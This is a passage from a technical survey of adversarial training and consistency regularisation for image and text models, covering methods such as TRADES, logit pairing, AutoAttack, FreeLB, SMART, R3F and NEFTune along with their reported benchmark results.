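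With labels for only 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, a network trained this way had a test error of 14.87%, compared with 18.56% for the same network trained with random perturbations. The method also helped when every image had a label. On MNIST it gave an error of 0.64%, compared with 1.11% for ordinary training, 0.84% for random perturbations and 0.71% for label-based adversarial training under the same norm.

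To test whether noisier training explains why random perturbations do worse than virtual adversarial training, Miyato and colleagues averaged the gradients from nine random perturbations at each step. This reduced the noise to about the level of virtual adversarial training early in the run, but random perturbations still did worse. Training with random perturbations penalizes the average curvature over all directions, whereas virtual adversarial training penalizes the largest curvature, which seems more useful to reduce.

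These results support virtual adversarial training as a regulariser. The ε that worked best on CIFAR-10 was far larger than those used to test defences, and it produced images that Miyato and colleagues describe as "on the verge of total corruption". They found that the trained network resisted virtual adversarial perturbations better than an ordinary one, but their test used the same short search as the training, so it is weak evidence of resistance to a stronger attack.

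### Logit pairing: agreement between raw scores

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) compared the logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Their loss is

L(x, y) + L(x + δ, y) + λ‖z(x) − z(x + δ)‖²,

where z is the list of logits and PGD finds the perturbation δ. They argued that adversarial training tells the network that a perturbed cat is still a cat, but not that it resembles the particular cat in the original photograph. The pairing term adds this information.

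Pairing logits is stricter than pairing probabilities because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The logits (2.2, 0) and (5.2, 3) both give the probabilities (0.9, 0.1), so their KL divergence is zero, but their squared distance is 3² + 3² = 18. On MNIST, Kannan and colleagues found that a KL penalty improved on PGD training but that logit pairing consistently did better. They suggested that logit pairing may do better because it is stricter, or because gradients of the KL divergence can become very small.

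The main result was on ImageNet, where nobody had yet made PGD training work. Training took about six days on 53 graphics processors. The perturbation budget was 16/255, and the attacks were targeted, meaning the attacker tries to make the network output one particular wrong class. PGD training on a mixture of clean and perturbed images gave 3.9% accuracy under attack, and adding logit pairing raised this to 27.9%.

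Kannan and colleagues also tried two penalties that use no adversarial examples and need much less computation. Clean logit pairing penalizes differences between the logits of two randomly chosen images, usually from different classes. Logit squeezing penalizes large logits. With Gaussian noise added during training, squeezing gave 86.4% accuracy against PGD on MNIST, close to the 93.2% from PGD training. This was odd because neither penalty uses any information about which perturbations are harmful.

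### TRADES: separating two kinds of error

The method that Zhang and colleagues proposed, called TRADES, starts from the reasons a classifier can fail under attack. It may have misclassified the clean input already (natural error), or it may have been right on the clean input while some allowed perturbation flips the prediction (boundary error). Since no input can be in both groups,

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

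If a classifier gets 10 of 100 clean images wrong and an attacker can change its predictions on 40 of the other 90, the robust error is 10% + 40% = 50%.

"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" illustrates the tension between natural error and robust error with the interval from 0 to 1, divided into stripes of width ε that are alternately labeled negative and positive. If ε is 0.1, there are ten stripes. A classifier that follows the stripes exactly has no natural error. But every point is within 0.1 of a boundary, so an attacker who can move points that far can flip every prediction, and the robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the points, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is only 50%.

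In this example, though, moving an input by ε can change the correct label as well as the prediction. The example shows that accuracy and robustness conflict when the perturbation budget is too large for the data, but it leaves open whether they must conflict when no allowed perturbation changes the correct label.

Boundary error is hard to minimise directly because a count of flipped predictions has no useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with a smooth upper bound. With two classes, the score f(x) is positive for one class and negative for the other. The product f(x) · f(x′) is positive if the clean input x and the perturbed input x′ get the same prediction, and zero or negative if x′ reaches or crosses the boundary. The bound applies a loss φ to this product, where φ falls as its argument rises and is at least 1 at zero. Every input that an attacker can flip has a worst-case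 loss of at least 1, so the average worst-case loss is at least as large as the boundary error.

For the hinge loss, φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0), their theorem says

R − N* ≤ (C − C*) + E[ max over x′ of φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) ],

where R is the robust error, N* is the lowest natural error any classifier could achieve, C is the classifier's average loss on clean inputs and C* is the lowest possible value of that loss. They also proved that the bound can't be improved in general, because there are data distributions for which it holds almost with equality. This doesn't mean it is tight for photographs.

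With more than two classes, the method is an extension that the theorem doesn't cover. In its usual form the loss is

L(x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL(p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x + δ)),

where β = 1/λ. The search for δ begins with a little random noise, because the gradient at the clean image is zero, as in virtual adversarial training. It then takes several PGD steps, each chosen to increase the disagreement. Logit pairing instead searches for perturbations that raise the label loss, and applies the label loss to them as well.

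The weight β controls the balance between the two errors. For a medium-sized CIFAR-10 network, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. Zhang and colleagues then used β = 6 on the same wide architecture as Mądry and colleagues. Under the same budget and 20-step attack, TRADES had 56.61% robust accuracy and 84.9% clean accuracy, compared with 47.04% and 87.3% for PGD training. Increasing the attack to 1,000 steps lowered the robust accuracy of TRADES only to 56.43%.

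TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions. Attackers needed perturbations 11.41% larger on average to fool it than to fool the runner-up. The attackers could see only the labels that the networks returned, so misleading gradients gave a network little protection.

### When the attack fails but the network isn't robust

A consistency loss falls if predictions become stable, but it also falls if the search stops finding perturbations that change them. A network can therefore reduce the loss through gradient masking, without making its predictions more stable.

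In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked an ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had trained with logit pairing and released. They kept the original evaluation's budget of 16/255 and targeted attack, but ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network predicted the attacker's target class on 98.6% of images. Increasing the steps from the released code's default of 20 to 100 was enough to lower accuracy considerably.

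Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that logit pairing sometimes made it bumpier. The attack then needed more steps, but it still succeeded. Kannan and colleagues replied that their 27.9% figure came from other networks, which they hadn't released. Engstrom and colleagues' result therefore doesn't directly refute the figure, but it leaves it with little support.

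In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested more versions of the method. They noted that the network Engstrom and colleagues attacked was trained with a label loss on clean images only, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining pairing with PGD training. They trained both kinds of network and attacked them with PGD, varying the step size and the number of steps and random starting points. The table gives their results on 1,000 MNIST digits with a budget of 0.3.

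| Training on MNIST | 40 small steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| PGD training, half the images perturbed | 95.6% | 88.2% |
| The same with adversarial logit pairing | 97.2% | 89.9% |
| PGD training, all images perturbed | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| The same with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 85.7% |

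Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing offered almost no protection. They created many local maxima in the loss surface, where an attack from a single starting point gets stuck. For some digits, only a few of 10,000 starting points led to a damaging perturbation.

Adversarial logit pairing held up better. When added to PGD training on an equal mix of clean and perturbed images, it raised accuracy under the strongest attack by 1.7 points on MNIST, 3.2 on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on a reduced version of ImageNet. When every training image was perturbed, the changes were −2.3, −0.3 and +0.2 points. With 1,000 test images, differences of a point or two could be chance. Mosbach and colleagues also left open whether the remaining gains were real or would disappear under an even stronger attack.

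Part of the gain from pairing may come simply from smaller logits. The pairing penalty depends on the scale of the logits, so halving all of them cuts it to a quarter without changing any predicted class. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, found that pairing shrank the logits of a CIFAR-10 network, reducing their variance from 8.31 to 4.02. They then added a penalty on large logits to ordinary adversarial training, which recovered slightly more than half of the improvement from pairing. But they measured that improvement with only ten steps of PGD, so some of it may be due to gradient masking.

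### How gradients become misleading

Large logits can make the computed gradient of the loss exactly zero. In the two-class case, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the right class. If the logit is 5, then 1 − p is 0.0067, which is small but usable. Multiplying all the network's logits by 10 doesn't change which class it assigns to any image, but it raises this logit to 50 and reduces 1 − p to about 2 × 10⁻²². A computer working to seven significant digits then rounds p to exactly 1, so the computed gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

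Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this effect in a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradient, and PGD then showed the network was much less robust than it had seemed.

In other cases a defence's design causes the problem. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on misleading gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially. PGD training was one of the two defences that did not rely on misleading gradients.

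The attack depends on why a defence's gradients are hard to use. Some defences include an operation without a useful gradient, such as one that cleans up the image before classification. The attack runs this operation as normal to get the prediction, but replaces it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. If the cleaning step barely changes the image, the approximation can be a function that returns the image unchanged. Other defences transform the image at random, so the attack averages the gradient over many random draws. A third group runs the image through a long series of computations in which gradients vanish or explode. For these, the attack searches over a different set of variables that avoids the series.

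### How to test for gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step one.
- An attack without access to the network's gradients succeeds more often than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds damaging perturbations where a gradient search finds none.
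- A much larger budget doesn't raise the attack's success rate.

None of these should happen if the gradient attack is working well.

The absence of these signs doesn't prove that a network is robust. Athalye and colleagues said the list might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat it as a conclusive test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected to this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They focused on defences that add random noise inside the network, which often owe their apparent robustness to gradient masking that the five signs don't reliably reveal.

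It is therefore better to attack the network in several ways, as AutoAttack does. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They start with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, they halve the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. When they halve it, they continue from the best perturbation so far. Researchers then don't have to choose the step size themselves, which the MNIST results above show they can do badly.

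One of these PGD attacks uses the ordinary label loss. The other uses a loss that rescaling the logits can't affect. In its simplest form, this loss for a correctly classified image is

−(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three largest logits in order. For logits of 5, 3 and 1 it is −2/4 = −0.5, and for 50, 30 and 10 it is still −0.5. The attack succeeds once another class overtakes the right one and the loss rises above zero.

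AutoAttack's third attack also uses gradients, but searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, from *Square Attack* (2019), is a random search that uses no gradients. The paper recommends it for networks with gradient masking, even when the attacker has full access to the network.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 networks it was lower by more than 10 points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence.

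### Does TRADES hold up?

Gradient masking is not a problem for stability training or virtual adversarial training when they are used as regularisers, because accuracy on ordinary or compressed photographs doesn't depend on how well an attack works. It is a more serious concern for TRADES, which is meant as a defence and, like logit pairing, rewards agreement between two of the network's own outputs.

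Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that some training runs go wrong. They trained the same network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, changing only the random seed. One run scored 24.4% against ten-step PGD and 20.3% against AutoAttack, a normal difference. Another scored 28.7% against PGD but only 10.4% against AutoAttack. Anyone who relied on PGD would have chosen the second network, although it was about half as robust. The gradient-free random search alone reduced the second network's accuracy to 12.2%, which is one of the warning signs above.

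They counted a run as unstable if its accuracy against PGD was at least 8 points higher than against the random search. On CIFAR-100, with 256 images per training step, all 10 runs were unstable with β = 1, 7 of 10 with β = 3, and none of 10 with β = 6. Smaller batches and larger learning rates also made instability more common. On CIFAR-10, 1 of 6 runs was unstable with β = 1, and none of 6 with β = 3 or β = 6.

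The original 56.61% came from CIFAR-10 with β = 6. Li and colleagues found no unstable runs in that setting, though they used a smaller network. Most of the later records in the earlier table also use the TRADES loss, and their scores come from AutoAttack. The loss therefore does produce real robustness, but PGD alone doesn't reliably show whether a particular run has achieved it.

In the unstable runs, the network sometimes classified perturbed training images more accurately than clean ones. This resembles the label leaking that Mądry and colleagues saw with single-step training, in which a network learns to infer the label from the perturbation. Li and colleagues think their network had instead settled in a region where the search could no longer find perturbations that changed its logits much. When instability began, the gradient of the KL term jumped while that of the label loss stayed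 fairly steady, which suggests that the KL term was the source.

Some runs recovered on their own after one unusually large training step, so Li and colleagues devised a way to trigger such a step. After each pass through the training data, they use the gradient to estimate how much further the loss could rise if the perturbation moved elsewhere in the allowed set. This estimate is close to zero when the search has converged. If it exceeds a threshold, they add Gaussian noise to the images in the next ten batches, which forces a large correction. With the seeds that had produced unstable runs, this method raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in normal runs, but accuracy against PGD fell from 27.6% to 24.5%.

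## Perturbing word embeddings to regularise text models

One-hot vectors can't change by small amounts, so Miyato and colleagues perturbed the embeddings instead in their 2016 work on text.

### The method step by step

The classifier looks up the embedding of each word and joins them into one long list, s. An average film review in IMDB, a standard dataset for telling positive reviews from negative ones, has 239 words. Each embedding has 256 numbers, so s has about 61,000 entries. Backpropagation then gives g, the gradient with respect to s of log p(y | s), the log-probability of the correct label. Moving along g makes the correct label more likely, so the harmful perturbation goes the opposite way:

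r = −ε · g/‖g‖₂.

The perturbation r is the Euclidean version of the fast gradient step. Training holds r fixed and adds −log p(y | s + r) to the ordinary loss, where s is the sequence of word embeddings.

ε limits the total size of the perturbation across all the words in a text. The embeddings of the words that most affect the predicted label move furthest. With ε = 5, which worked well on IMDB, an even spread would change each number in the embeddings by about 0.02.

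The label-free version applies virtual adversarial training, described above for images, to s. It could therefore also use IMDB's 50,000 unlabeled reviews.

Unlike pixel values, embeddings are learned, so a model can weaken the effect of a fixed-size perturbation by making its embeddings larger. Suppose an embedding contains the number 1 and the next layer multiplies it by 0.1. A perturbation of 0.02 changes the result by 0.002. If training makes the embedding 100 times larger and the weight 100 times smaller, the result for clean text is the same, but the perturbation now changes it by only 0.00002. The adversarial loss falls even though the model has learned nothing useful.

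To prevent this, Miyato and colleagues normalise the embeddings. They subtract each number's average over the vocabulary and divide by its standard deviation, weighting words by frequency. This keeps the numbers' typical size at about 1, however training scales them. Without perturbations, normalisation raised the IMDB error slightly, from 7.33% to 7.39%.

### Results on reviews and news

The table gives error rates on 25,000 IMDB test reviews. The model was an LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time, and every version started from a language model trained on the same reviews.

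| Perturbations in training | Test error |
|---|---|
| None | 7.39% |
| Random, with label loss | 7.20% |
| Random, with consistency loss | 6.78% |
| Adversarial, with label loss | 6.21% |
| Adversarial, with consistency loss | 5.91% |
| Both adversarial losses | 6.09% |

The best version made about 370 fewer mistakes than the baseline. Random perturbations with a consistency loss achieved around two fifths of that improvement, so part of the benefit came from using unlabeled reviews and penalizing inconsistent predictions. But with either loss, adversarial perturbations outperformed random ones by almost a percentage point. Miyato and colleagues point out that, as with images, random noise barely raises the loss because it is nearly perpendicular to the gradient.

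The method also changed which words had similar embeddings. After language-model training, "bad" was the third-closest word to "good", presumably because both fit the same places in a sentence. It was still sixth with random perturbations, but fell to 19th with adversarial training and 21st with the label-free version. Adversarial training pushes the two words apart because a small perturbation that turned "good" into "bad" would reverse the meaning of a review.

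Gains on other datasets were smaller. Using both losses cut the error from 6.24% to 5.40% on electronics reviews and from 7.40% to 6.97% on news topics. On Rotten Tomatoes, which contains film-review snippets averaging 20 words, the label-free version alone raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%, while the label-based version lowered it to 16.8%. Training used fewer than 10,000 labeled snippets and almost 8 million unlabeled reviews. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the consistency loss overwhelmed the label loss, so training favored stable predictions over correct ones.

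The method is only a regulariser and is "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary". The test errors above are therefore the right measure of success, but they don't show whether changing a word in the input would change the classifier's prediction.

### Perturbing models that predict the next word

A language model that predicts the next word also has output embeddings, one vector wᵢ for each word i in its vocabulary. It summarises the text so far as a vector h, and the score of word i is wᵢ · h. Wang, Gong and Liu (2019), in *Improving Neural Language Modeling via Adversarial Training*, perturbed the output embedding of the correct word. The worst perturbation of length ε is exactly −εh/‖h‖, so finding it takes almost no extra computation. It lowers the word's score by ε‖h‖. If h has length 10 and ε is 0.1, the score drops by 1, which reduces a probability of 0.5 to 0.27.

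They also proved that if a word still has the highest score in some context after this perturbation, every other word's embedding must be more than ε away. Otherwise the perturbation could move the word's embedding onto its neighbour's, and the two words would score the same. This may be why "good" and "bad" separated in the earlier experiment, although that experiment perturbed input embeddings in a model that classified whole reviews.

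Researchers measure language models by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, where lower is better. Wang and colleagues reported perplexities of 46.01 on Penn Treebank and 38.07 on WikiText-2, two standard text collections. Both were records for a single model at the time.

Perturbing the input embeddings gave less consistent results. In *Adversarial Training with Contrastive Learning in NLP*, Rim, Heo and Choi (2021) perturbed one word per sentence. Perplexity improved from 22.42 to 21.67 on the large WikiText-103 collection but worsened from 36.13 to 36.46 on the much smaller Penn Treebank. They then added a contrastive loss, which pulls the internal representation of the perturbed text towards that of the original and away from those of other texts. On Penn Treebank, perplexity fell to 29.08 when they compared each text with ten others but rose to 36.85 with twenty,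 so the gain evidently depends on careful tuning.

### FreeLB: using every step of the search

By 2019, most text classifiers started from a pretrained transformer, the network design behind today's language models. BERT and its successor RoBERTa first learned to fill in missing words in large amounts of text. Fine-tuning then adapted them to a particular task, often with only a few thousand labeled examples, which models this large can easily overfit.

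Researchers compared fine-tuning methods on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks. In RTE and MNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. RTE has about 2,500 training examples and MNLI about 393,000. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in SST-2, whether a film review is positive. The best models passed the human average on GLUE in 2019, so the scores below are mainly of historical interest, but they can still be used to compare the training methods.

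Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, started from PGD. At each step of the search, backpropagation can compute the gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost while it computes the gradient for the embeddings, but PGD uses only the weight gradient at the final perturbation. FreeLB uses all of them. For each batch of sentences, it

1. adds a small random perturbation to the embeddings,
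2. computes the loss and both gradients,
3. saves the weight gradient and moves the perturbation in the direction that raises the loss, staying within the budget,
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 several times, then updates the weights once with the average of the saved gradients.

This is like training on a batch several times larger, in which each sentence appears with perturbations from mild to severe. An earlier shortcut, FreeAT, updated the weights after every step, so it always used perturbations computed for the previous weights.

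Dropout causes a similar problem because it switches off different units in each pass, so each step of the search attacks a slightly different network. Zhu and colleagues kept the same units off for the whole search, which raised the median score from 69.3 to 71.1 on CoLA and from 87.1 to 88.1 on RTE. Unlike Miyato and colleagues, they didn't normalise the embeddings.

FreeLB raised the overall GLUE test score of BERT-base from 78.3 to 79.4 and that of an ensemble of RoBERTa models from 88.5 to 88.8. With single RoBERTa models on the development data, FreeLB scored 0.1 points higher than PGD on MNLI and 1.4 points higher on CoLA. Its 0.7-point lead on RTE is less certain, because scores on that task varied by more than a point between runs that differed only in their random seed.

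### SMART: limiting each update as well

*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) uses a consistency loss that adds the KL divergences in both directions. A single gradient step finds the perturbation, which may change each number in the embeddings by at most 0.00001. The step is large enough to push most numbers with a noticeable gradient to that limit, so the result is close to a fast-gradient-sign perturbation.

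SMART also limits how much each weight update can change the model's predictions. A second penalty discourages predictions on clean text from moving away from those of a running average of the model's earlier versions. Together with the first penalty, which keeps predictions stable when the input changes, it is meant to stop fine-tuning from discarding what the model learned in pretraining.

With the smaller BERT, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI and from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE. Jiang and colleagues removed each penalty in turn to find out which was responsible for the gains.

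| BERT fine-tuning | MNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 63.5% |
| SMART | 85.6% | 71.2% |
| Without the adversarial penalty | 84.8% | 70.8% |
| Without the limit on updates | 85.4% | 71.2% |

Most of the gain on MNLI disappeared without the adversarial penalty, but on the much smaller RTE, either penalty alone gave almost the whole gain. With so few examples, the main benefit seems to come from stabilising the model, which can also be done without searching for harmful perturbations.

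### ALUM: perturbations during pretraining

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, applied the perturbations earlier, during pretraining. Their method, ALUM, adds a consistency loss while the model learns to fill in missing words. They preferred this to a label loss because the "label" is just the word in the original text, and another word may fit equally well. They weighted the consistency loss ten times as heavily in pretraining as in fine-tuning.

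The search takes only one gradient step, but it still slows training. Liu and colleagues trained BERT normally for 500,000 steps and then with ALUM for another 500,000. They compared it with an ordinary BERT trained for 1.6 million steps, which took about the same time. On SQuAD, a test in which models find the answer to a question in a passage, the F1 score (a measure of overlap with the right answer) was 88.5 for BERT after a million ordinary steps, 89.6 after 1.6 million and 90.8 with ALUM. Nearly half of ALUM's 2.3-point gain over the million-step BERT could therefore have come from training longer. On MNLI the three scores were 84.5%, 85.0% and 85.8%.

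RoBERTa's improvement is harder to attribute to longer training. Another 100,000 steps of ordinary pretraining raised its MNLI accuracy only from 90.2% to 90.3%, whereas the same number of steps with ALUM instead raised it to 90.9%. ALUM's gains were small on most other GLUE tasks, and on one of them the score fell by 0.3 points.

### Can random noise replace the search?

In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) argued that the adversarial search was unnecessary. Their method, R3F, keeps SMART's two-way KL penalty but compares the clean prediction with the prediction after adding random noise to the embeddings. It is essentially stability training for text. If a forward pass takes one unit of compute and backpropagation takes two, an ordinary training step takes three units and R3F takes four. SMART and FreeLB take at least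 six, plus three for each additional search step.

The table shows scores for RoBERTa's larger version on GLUE's development data.

| Method | MNLI | CoLA | SST-2 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 90.2 | 68.0 | 96.4 | Zhu and colleagues |
| PGD | 90.5 | 69.7 | 96.4 | Zhu and colleagues |
| FreeLB | 90.6 | 71.1 | 96.7 | Zhu and colleagues |
| SMART | 91.1 | 70.6 | 96.9 | Jiang and colleagues |
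| ALUM, in pretraining only | 90.9 | 68.2 | 96.6 | Liu and colleagues |
| R3F, best of ten runs | 91.1 | 71.2 | 97.0 | Aghajanyan and colleagues |
| R3F, median of ten runs | 91.1 | 70.6 | 96.2 | Aghajanyan and colleagues |

R3F's best runs match or beat the adversarial methods on all three tasks, but the FreeLB scores are medians of five runs. FreeLB has the higher median on CoLA and SST-2. The comparison with SMART is fairer because Aghajanyan and colleagues ran SMART themselves, with ten random seeds on three tasks, and R3F had the higher median and maximum on each.

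They also included a stronger baseline, with longer fine-tuning and a correction to the optimiser. These changes alone raised the median MNLI score from 90.2 to 90.8, two thirds of the way to R3F's 91.1. When a study compares a new method only with the original RoBERTa scores, some of the apparent gain may therefore come from better ordinary training.

R3F requires little computation, which made it practical for models that write summaries. On a collection of Reddit posts, it raised ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a human summary, from 24.2 to 30.3. Aghajanyan and colleagues attribute the gains to less "representational collapse", the loss of general knowledge during fine-tuning. To test this, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on film reviews, froze it, and trained a single linear layer on top for each of six other tasks. R3F or a close variant scored highest on all six, ahead of SMART. *Representation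 Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, a 2022 paper on the same problem, accepted that R3F outperformed FreeLB and SMART and used it as the baseline instead of them.

### Why the two sets of noise experiments disagree

On IMDB, Miyato and colleagues had tried random noise with a consistency loss, the same combination as R3F, and it did clearly worse than searching for adversarial perturbations. One difference is that their LSTM had seen little text beyond the reviews, whereas RoBERTa had been pretrained on a huge collection. Preserving what RoBERTa learned in pretraining may matter more than smoothing its predictions in the most sensitive directions. SMART's results on RTE also suggest this.

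The size of R3F's noise suggests another explanation. The noise has a scale of 0.00001, the same as SMART's limit on the change to each embedding number. In RoBERTa-large, a 100-token input has about 100,000 of these numbers. By the √n rule from the linear classifier, the worst perturbation should shift the model's scores roughly 300 times as much as random noise of the same size. KL divergence grows with the square of a small shift, so R3F's penalty should be tens of thousands of times smaller than SMART's. It is hard to see how such a small penalty could produce similar gains.

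Dropout may explain R3F's results. R3F makes two forward passes, and its fine-tuning used 10% dropout. If each pass dropped different units, dropout would change the predictions much more than the noise did, and the penalty would mostly train the model to make similar predictions regardless of which units were dropped. This is a conjecture, because Aghajanyan and colleagues don't state whether both passes dropped the same units. *R-Drop* (2021) uses this effect deliberately. It runs each input through the model twice with different dropout and penalizes the KL divergence between the two predictions, without perturbing the embeddings. It raised average GLUE development scores by 1.21 points for BERT and 0.80 for RoBERTa.

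The GLUE results therefore support consistency losses in fine-tuning more clearly than they support either adversarial search or embedding noise.

### NEFTune: noise in chatbot training

*NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to generative models. It added noise to the embeddings during instruction fine-tuning, which helps turn a pretrained language model into a chatbot by training it on examples of requests and good responses. The method keeps the ordinary loss on the response and does not search for a perturbation, run a second pass or add a consistency loss.

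The method adds a random value between −1 and 1, multiplied by α/√(Ld), to each entry in the embeddings, where L is the number of tokens, d is the number of entries per embedding and α sets the strength. Dividing by √(Ld) keeps the total Euclidean length of the noise near α/√3 for texts of any length. With α = 5 and 512 tokens of 4,096 entries each, no entry changes by more than about 0.0035, which is still hundreds of times more than in R3F. At the strengths used in the experiments, the noise didn't move any token's embedding closer to another token's embedding than to its own original.

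Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and responses. They evaluated it with AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of an older OpenAI model. Adding noise to the word embeddings raised the share of comparisons the model won from 29.8% to 64.7%. With three other training sets, the gains were 8 to 9 percentage points. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning changed little.

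The Alpaca gain probably overstates the improvement in quality. The average answer grew from 375 to 1,062 characters, and judges tend to prefer longer answers. Jain and colleagues tested the effect of length by making an ordinary fine-tuned model write more. On the first Llama model, noise had raised the win rate from 32.4% to 62.0%. Asking the ordinary model for long, comprehensive answers raised its win rate to 48.0%, and forcing it to write as much as the noise-trained model raised it only to 38.6%. Length therefore explains some but not all of the gain. When members of the team compared 140 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which, they preferred the noise-trained model in 75% of the pairs that weren't ties. GPT-4, judging pairs from the same two models, gave it a score of 93%. The team had also chosen the noise strength by its AlpacaEval score, which favours the method.

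"NEFTune: Noisy Embeddings Improve Instruction Finetuning" suggests that adding noise to word embeddings stops the model from memorising the exact wording and length of the training responses. Consistent with this, the model trained with noise had a higher loss on its training data and a slightly lower loss on a different instruction set. However, the paper acknowledges that it has no conclusive explanation of why the method works.

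NEFTune also directly compares random noise with adversarial search. For the first Llama model on a larger instruction set, the win rate was 62.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, 63.5% with FreeLB and 67.5% with random noise, this time with ChatGPT as the judge. The team had tuned FreeLB's settings, and Tom Goldstein, a senior member of the team, had helped develop FreeLB. However, the comparison covers only one model and one dataset, and the judge may favour longer answers.

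Later results vary with the test. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) combined NEFTune with an improved training set and raised the win rate on a harder version of AlpacaEval from 3.16% to 7.88%, with answers of almost the same length. This is further evidence that longer answers don't fully explain the higher win rates, though the better data may account for part of the gain. On MT-Bench, another test of chatbot answers, NEFTune gave no consistent improvement.

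### Work in 2025 and 2026

*Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) added noise inside selected layers instead of at the embeddings. For Mistral-7B, the best setting for an instruction-following test raised the score from 11.46 to 14.42, and the best setting for a reasoning test raised that score from 38.84 to 41.49. The two settings used very different noise strengths, 0.001 and 0.1. On broader tests, noise sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Picking the best of many settings for each test also makes some improvement likely by chance.

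*Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) defends the search for adversarial perturbations. It repeats the right-angle argument against random noise and reports that adversarial training helps most when developers fine-tune only a small share of a model's weights on scarce, noisy data. The geometry is correct, but it shows only that noise raises the loss less than an adversarial perturbation of the same size. It doesn't show which regularises better, especially since developers can choose a different strength for each. In NEFTune's comparison, the weaker perturbation produced the better chatbot.

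Researchers still use or discuss both approaches. A February 2026 survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, gives FreeLB as its example of adversarial training that improves how language models generalise. Small, specialised projects use NEFTune's noise. *Bring Remote Sensing Object Detect Into Nature Language Model* (2025) uses it to teach a model to find objects in aerial and satellite images, and *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) uses it to teach a model to pick out companies, dates and sums of money in 1,693 financial sentences. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) leaves training unchanged and appends random embeddings to the input when the model answers. The largest developers rarely publish their full fine-tuning recipes, so it is unclear whether any of them perturb embeddings to regularise their main models.

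## Training text classifiers against changed words

Someone trying to evade a text classifier can change only the words they type. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore argued in 2017 that perturbed embeddings are not real adversarial examples and that defences should train on altered text. In most later work on this idea, the attacker can replace words with synonyms.

The perturbation set is a list of allowed words for each position in the text, containing the original word and its synonyms. The attacker picks one word from each list. A sentence of 20 words with five synonyms each has six choices per position, which makes 6²⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, possible sentences. Checking them all at a million per second would take more than a century. For IMDB film reviews, which are much longer, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) counted a median of 10³¹ allowed versions per review, and 10²⁷¹ for the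 review with the most, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*.

Researchers usually build lists of substitute words by finding words with similar embeddings. Ordinary embeddings can place "good" close to "bad", so Jia and colleagues used "counter-fitted" embeddings, which keep opposites apart. They allowed at most eight neighbours per word and excluded any that a language model scored as too unlikely in the sentence.

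There are too many of these sentences to train on each one. A method can instead search for a few damaging ones, train on a continuous region that contains them all, or minimise a proven upper limit on the damage any of them could do.

### Searching for damaging swaps

A gradient with respect to a word's embedding can estimate how much a swap would raise the loss:

change in loss ≈ (new embedding − old embedding) · gradient.

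Suppose each word's embedding has only two numbers. "Film" is (0.4, 0.1), and the gradient of the loss at its position is (2, −1). Replacing it with "movie" at (0.5, 0.1) should raise the loss by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Replacing it with "picture" at (0.4, −0.3) should raise it by −0.4 × −1 = 0.4, so "picture" looks more damaging. One forward pass and one backpropagation are enough to score every candidate at every position, but the scores are only estimates, because the gradient gives the slope at the original word and the loss may curve between that word and its replacement.

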